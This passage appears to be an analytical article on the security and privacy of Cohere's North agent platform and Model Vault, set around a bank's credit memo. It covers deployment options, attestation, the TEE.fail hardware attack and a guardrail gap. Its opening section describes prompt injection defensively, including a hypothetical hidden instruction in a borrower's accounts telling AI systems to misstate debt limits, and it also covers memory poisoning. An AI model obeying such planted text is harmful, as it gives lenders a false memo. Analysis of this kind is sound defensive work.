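Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that such attacks may never be completely preventable. A company therefore also has to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

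The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that data theft becomes possible when an agent can access private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. The memo agent can access private loan files and reads accounts written by borrowers. Blocking its outgoing actions would make theft much harder, but the bank would have to block web searches too.

A hidden instruction can also do harm without any forbidden action. Suppose a borrower's accounts contain a hidden instruction for AI systems to describe the company as within its debt limit. The agent is allowed to read the accounts, and writing the memo is its job. If it follows the instruction, the memo could be wrong even though every access and approval rule worked correctly. Using code to divide the debt by the earnings and compare the result with the limit gives some protection, but the model still has to extract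 the right figures.

If the agent stores a false fact in memory, it may repeat the mistake every week, long after the document that caused it is gone. If each weekly run has a 0.5% chance of storing a false fact and nobody removes it, the chance of at least one false fact in memory after a year is about 23%. For sensitive work, it is safer to let the agent start each run without old conclusions and take lasting rules from a library.

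Approvals help only if people read the requests. If an employee receives 40 a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about once every 25 working days. Reading each for 20 seconds would take about 13 minutes a day, and after hundreds of correct requests many people will approve without looking. The bank could instead allow harmless actions, block those the agent never needs and ask only about the few that are hard to undo. Someone who gets four requests a day is much more likely to read them.

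### Security fixes in October and November

Until 17 November, guardrails didn't scan replies that North delivers whole instead of streaming word by word. These include chats that run in the background and some requests from other software. Versions 2.1.1 and 2.0.6 fixed the fault. The release notes don't give the date it began, but if it was present when North 2 launched, it lasted six weeks. The update to version 1.15 on the same day doesn't list this fix, so that version either never had the fault or still had it.

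Cohere fixed several other faults in the same period:

| Date | Fault | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Users could exceed their limit on code sandbox sessions by using several conversations | 2.0, 1.15 |
| 4 November | A security issue in North Admin | 2.0, 1.15, 1.14 |
| 10 November | Security issues in agents and automations | 2.0 |
| 17 November | Security issues in backend authentication and in Tables | 2.1, 2.0, 1.15 |
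| 17 November | Penetration test findings in the Python sandbox | 2.1, 2.0, 1.15 |
| 17 November | Users could change or remove their own role on a shared library | 2.1 |

Several of these fixes cover version 1.15 or older, so North 2's redesign probably didn't cause those problems. It is also a good sign that someone ran penetration tests and that Cohere acted on the findings. Customers on older releases have a clear reason to update.

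The notes don't include severity ratings for the security issues or information on whether anyone exploited them. It's also unclear whether users could give themselves more power over a shared library or only reduce their own access. The number of fixes doesn't show that North is less secure than its competitors, since a company that publishes fewer details may have just as many faults.

Kerner lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 as North's certifications. These cover how a company manages security and AI, but don't guarantee that its code has no faults. Cohere has also hired its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo.

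The update doesn't check replies that North has already delivered. A bank that relied on guardrails for background chats before 17 November should scan the stored conversations for personal information, unless its retention settings have already deleted them.

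## Where the products can run

North's permissions and approvals apply to the bank's own employees and agents. Which outsiders could read the bank's documents depends mostly on whose computers run the software:

| Where it runs | Embed 5 and Rerank 5 | North 2 | Who maintains it | Outsiders who could read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's API | Yes | No | Cohere | Cohere |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Not listed | Microsoft | Microsoft |
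| Amazon SageMaker | Yes | Not listed | Amazon | Amazon |
| OpenRouter | Yes | No | OpenRouter and the model's host | Both |
| Model Vault | Yes | Its models only | Cohere | Cohere and the cloud provider, during processing |
| Model Vault Encrypted | Yes | Some of its models | Cohere | Nobody, if the protection holds |
| Customer's private cloud | Yes | Yes | The customer | The cloud provider, in principle |
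| Customer's own servers | Yes | Yes | The customer | Nobody |
| Network cut off from the internet | Yes | Yes | The customer | Nobody |

Cohere's release notes mention private deployment for Rerank 5 but not for Embed 5. However, Cohere includes the Embed family in its general list of products that customers can run privately.

Cohere's API gives customers the least control. Cohere deletes logged prompts and outputs after 30 days, according to ConductAtlas' *Cohere Enterprise Data Commitments*, which tracks changes to the company's terms. Customers can opt out of having their data used for training and can apply for zero retention. Cohere's safety and security teams may read prompts and outputs if the company detects possible misuse, according to its own *Enterprise Data Commitments*. Microsoft hosts partners' models in Foundry and processes the prompts. Cohere says it has no access to customers'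 data on other companies' clouds.

Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says the customer is responsible for the infrastructure in a private deployment, including compatible hardware and drivers, with Cohere's support. Cohere's *Private deployments* says setup typically takes less than a day, but that can't include the time needed to buy the GPUs.

A network cut off from the internet is the most private option but also the least convenient. North's web search, its PitchBook connector and any model hosted outside the network won't work there. Someone also has to carry in every update by hand, and Cohere released updates to North 2 on six dates between 27 October and 17 November, including several with security fixes.

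Model Vault, which Cohere launched in January 2026, gives each customer dedicated GPUs and model servers that Cohere maintains. Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview* says customers still share the login system and some underlying computing resources. North itself runs in the customer's network and sends only model requests to the vault, according to Cohere's *Model Vault*. Cohere doesn't retain prompts or responses by default, but text sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it, and someone with enough access to the machine could read it.

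### How the encrypted vault works

Model Vault Encrypted protects data during processing by using confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. It combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU running in a special mode. The public beta, which opened on 22 October, uses Nvidia H100 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

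Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how the customer's software checks the vault before it sends anything. If the bank wants Rerank 5 to score the credit-quality note, the process is roughly this:

1. When the vault starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these changes the fingerprints.
2. The protected environment generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays in protected memory, and the hardware signs the public key together with the fingerprints.
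3. A Cohere program on the bank's side, called the proxy, requests this signed evidence. It checks that the signatures come from genuine chips.
4. The proxy compares the fingerprints with a published list of approved values. If they don't match, it refuses the connection and the note never leaves the bank.
5. If everything matches, the proxy encrypts the question and the note with the public key. The network and the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, carry only encrypted text.
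6. The protected environment decrypts the request, Rerank 5 scores the note, and the scores go back encrypted.

On AMD processors, the evidence in steps 2 and 3 looks like this in simplified form:

$$E=\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m,\;k_{\text{pub}},\;r)$$

Here $m$ is the set of fingerprints, $k_{\text{pub}}$ is the public key and $r$ is a random number the proxy has just chosen. If an attacker altered the software, $m$ would be wrong. If the attacker swapped in a different public key to intercept the note, the chip's signature wouldn't cover it. The random number stops the attacker from reusing evidence from before the machine was compromised.

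On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence instead and issues a token valid for only a few minutes. When the feature appeared in September, Kerner (2026) noted in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that it wasn't clear whether verification happened once at startup or for every request. Cohere's documentation now says that the proxy verifies each session before exchanging data, and that every response includes a certificate the bank can keep for an audit.

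The fingerprints show which code is running but not whether it is trustworthy. If the approved version secretly saved every prompt, it would still pass the check. Cohere says its code for the vault is open source and built reproducibly, so an outsider can compile it and see whether the fingerprints match. This gives much more assurance than Cohere's word alone, provided somebody reads the code. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware makers and the cloud platform is closed, so outsiders can't inspect it this way.

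### What the encryption doesn't protect

Cohere lists physical attacks on the hardware among the remaining risks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published one such attack, called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge the evidence that a proxy checks, including for workloads on Nvidia GPUs.

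The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which rules out most outsiders. But a cloud provider has both, and the encrypted vault is supposed to keep the provider out too. So the claim that Microsoft can't read the data depends partly on how well Microsoft guards its own data centers.

Cohere also lists side channels as a risk, meaning leaks through indirect signs such as timing or processor cache use. The infrastructure also exposes the model's name and the size and timing of each message, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets were often enough to tell whether someone was asking a chatbot about a particular topic. They studied ordinary encrypted connections, so the result may not fully apply to Cohere's vault.

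The operator can also stop the service at any time. Encryption prevents Cohere or Microsoft from reading the bank's request, but not from refusing to process it.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists two weaknesses inside the protected environment: vulnerable model-serving code and applications that log the text. Similar problems can occur on the bank's side. North stores conversations outside the vault, so an attacker who breaks into North doesn't need to break the encryption.

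*OpenPcc*, a June 2026 paper on confidential AI services, argues that a service should combine end-to-end privacy, commercially available hardware and a basis for trust that users can verify independently of the operator. Cohere's vault runs on commercial hardware. Independent verification is harder to judge, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia vouch for the chips but Cohere publishes the approved fingerprints and supplies the proxy. A cautious bank would have an outside auditor rebuild the software and inspect the proxy.

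### Open models in the vault

Since 3 November, Model Vault has also run open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. The encrypted version supports fewer of them:

| Models | Standard vault | Encrypted vault |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Embed, Rerank and Parse | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere's Command | Yes | No |
| Gemma (Google), GPT-OSS (OpenAI), Phi (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes |
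| Qwen (Alibaba), Ministral and Devstral (Mistral AI) | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, GLM (Z.ai), MiMo (Xiaomi), Nemotron (Nvidia) | Yes | No |

Size explains at least some of the gaps. Every model in the encrypted vault has to run on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*. Command A+ is too large to fit, since its 218 billion parameters take up 109 GB even at half a byte each. Embed 5 Pro needs only about 5 GB at two bytes per parameter. Cohere says it plans to add larger models.

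This limit matters for RAG because the language model that writes the answer receives the same confidential text as the reranker. If the bank runs Embed 5 and Rerank 5 in an encrypted vault but Command A+ in a standard one, the credit-quality note is exposed in memory while Command A+ writes the answer. To protect the whole process, the bank would have to use a smaller model in the encrypted vault or run Command A+ on its own servers.

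Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that untrusted open models can leak data even when customers host them privately. For example, an agent built on such a model could put confidential information in a web search. Confidential computing wouldn't stop that, so North's limits on tools are still necessary.

### What Cohere means by sovereign AI

Cohere sells these options as "sovereign" AI. In its 3 November announcement on Releasebot, it defines the term as control over where data is, who can access it, which models a customer uses and how the AI runs. Cohere says little about how the AI runs except that the provider shouldn't dictate it.

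Customers can't always combine these kinds of control. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* lists the United States, the European Union and Canada as regions for standard vaults, but only the United States for encrypted ones, with the other two "coming soon". A German bank using Model Vault therefore can't yet have its data both processed in Europe and encrypted during processing.

Location also doesn't settle which country's laws apply. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. Encrypting data during processing helps protect against such demands. Cohere argues that it couldn't be compelled to hand over prompts from an encrypted vault, because it has neither the keys nor a stored copy.

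Cohere's merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha is meant to strengthen Cohere's position in Europe. The two signed a definitive agreement on 16 September, and Kerner puts the deal at roughly $20 billion. Cohere said the combined company would keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office would remain a research center, and its co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer would become Cohere's chief operating officer. At signing, the deal still needed final regulatory approvals.

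European governments may find a Canadian-German supplier easier to hire and hold to account than an American one. But the merger doesn't change which chips the models run on or make the models more capable.

### Is the extra control worth it?

The best argument for Cohere's approach is that a supplier can change its terms, and customers who rely on its promises may have little warning. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to react to such changes. Cohere could still change software running in an encrypted vault, but the software's fingerprints would change too, and the customer could inspect the new code.

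Open models also make it easier to leave a supplier. The bank could move Command A+ or a Qwen model from Cohere's vault to its own servers and keep using it. Leaving would be harder with Embed 5, because Cohere hasn't announced downloadable weights and switching to another model would mean re-embedding the whole collection.

With this approach, customers still depend on American companies. Standard vaults run on Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*, and the encrypted beta runs on Azure. The security check also relies on American firms. On AMD processors, for example, the proxy uses an Nvidia service to verify the GPU, so an outage of that service could stop new sessions. A company with its own servers avoids the cloud provider and the remote check, but it will eventually need replacement chips.

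Dedicated hardware can also be expensive if it is often idle. In an older price list, Cohere charged $57.50 an hour for one instance of Command A+, or about $504,000 a year if it ran continuously. It now charges per GPU. For reranking, an A100 running Rerank 5 Fast at full speed could handle about 6,700 searches an hour, each with 100 candidates of 1,000 tokens. The same searches would cost about $13.50 through Cohere's API. If the chip were busy only a tenth of the time, it would have to cost less than $1.35 an hour, including staff and electricity, to be cheaper than the API. Many companies would be paying extra for privacy, which may be reasonable only for sensitive documents such as loan files.

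Customers who run the products in Model Vault or on an isolated network can also lose some capability, though how much depends on the product. Embed 5 and Rerank 5 are small enough to run almost anywhere, and Embed 5 did about as well as the best closed competitors in AIMultiple's test. North's agents are more affected because they depend on a language model. Developers of the strongest closed models don't let customers download them, so a bank can't run those models in Model Vault or on an isolated network. Kerner notes that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, pitched the merged company on trust and governability rather than capability.

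A bank can limit the loss by dividing the work between two models. For the Monday memo, a closed model could look for public news about borrowers while a model on the bank's own servers reads the loan agreements. The bank would need to word the closed model's instructions carefully, because asking whether Alder Foods is about to breach its debt limit would reveal almost as much to an outside company as the loan file would.
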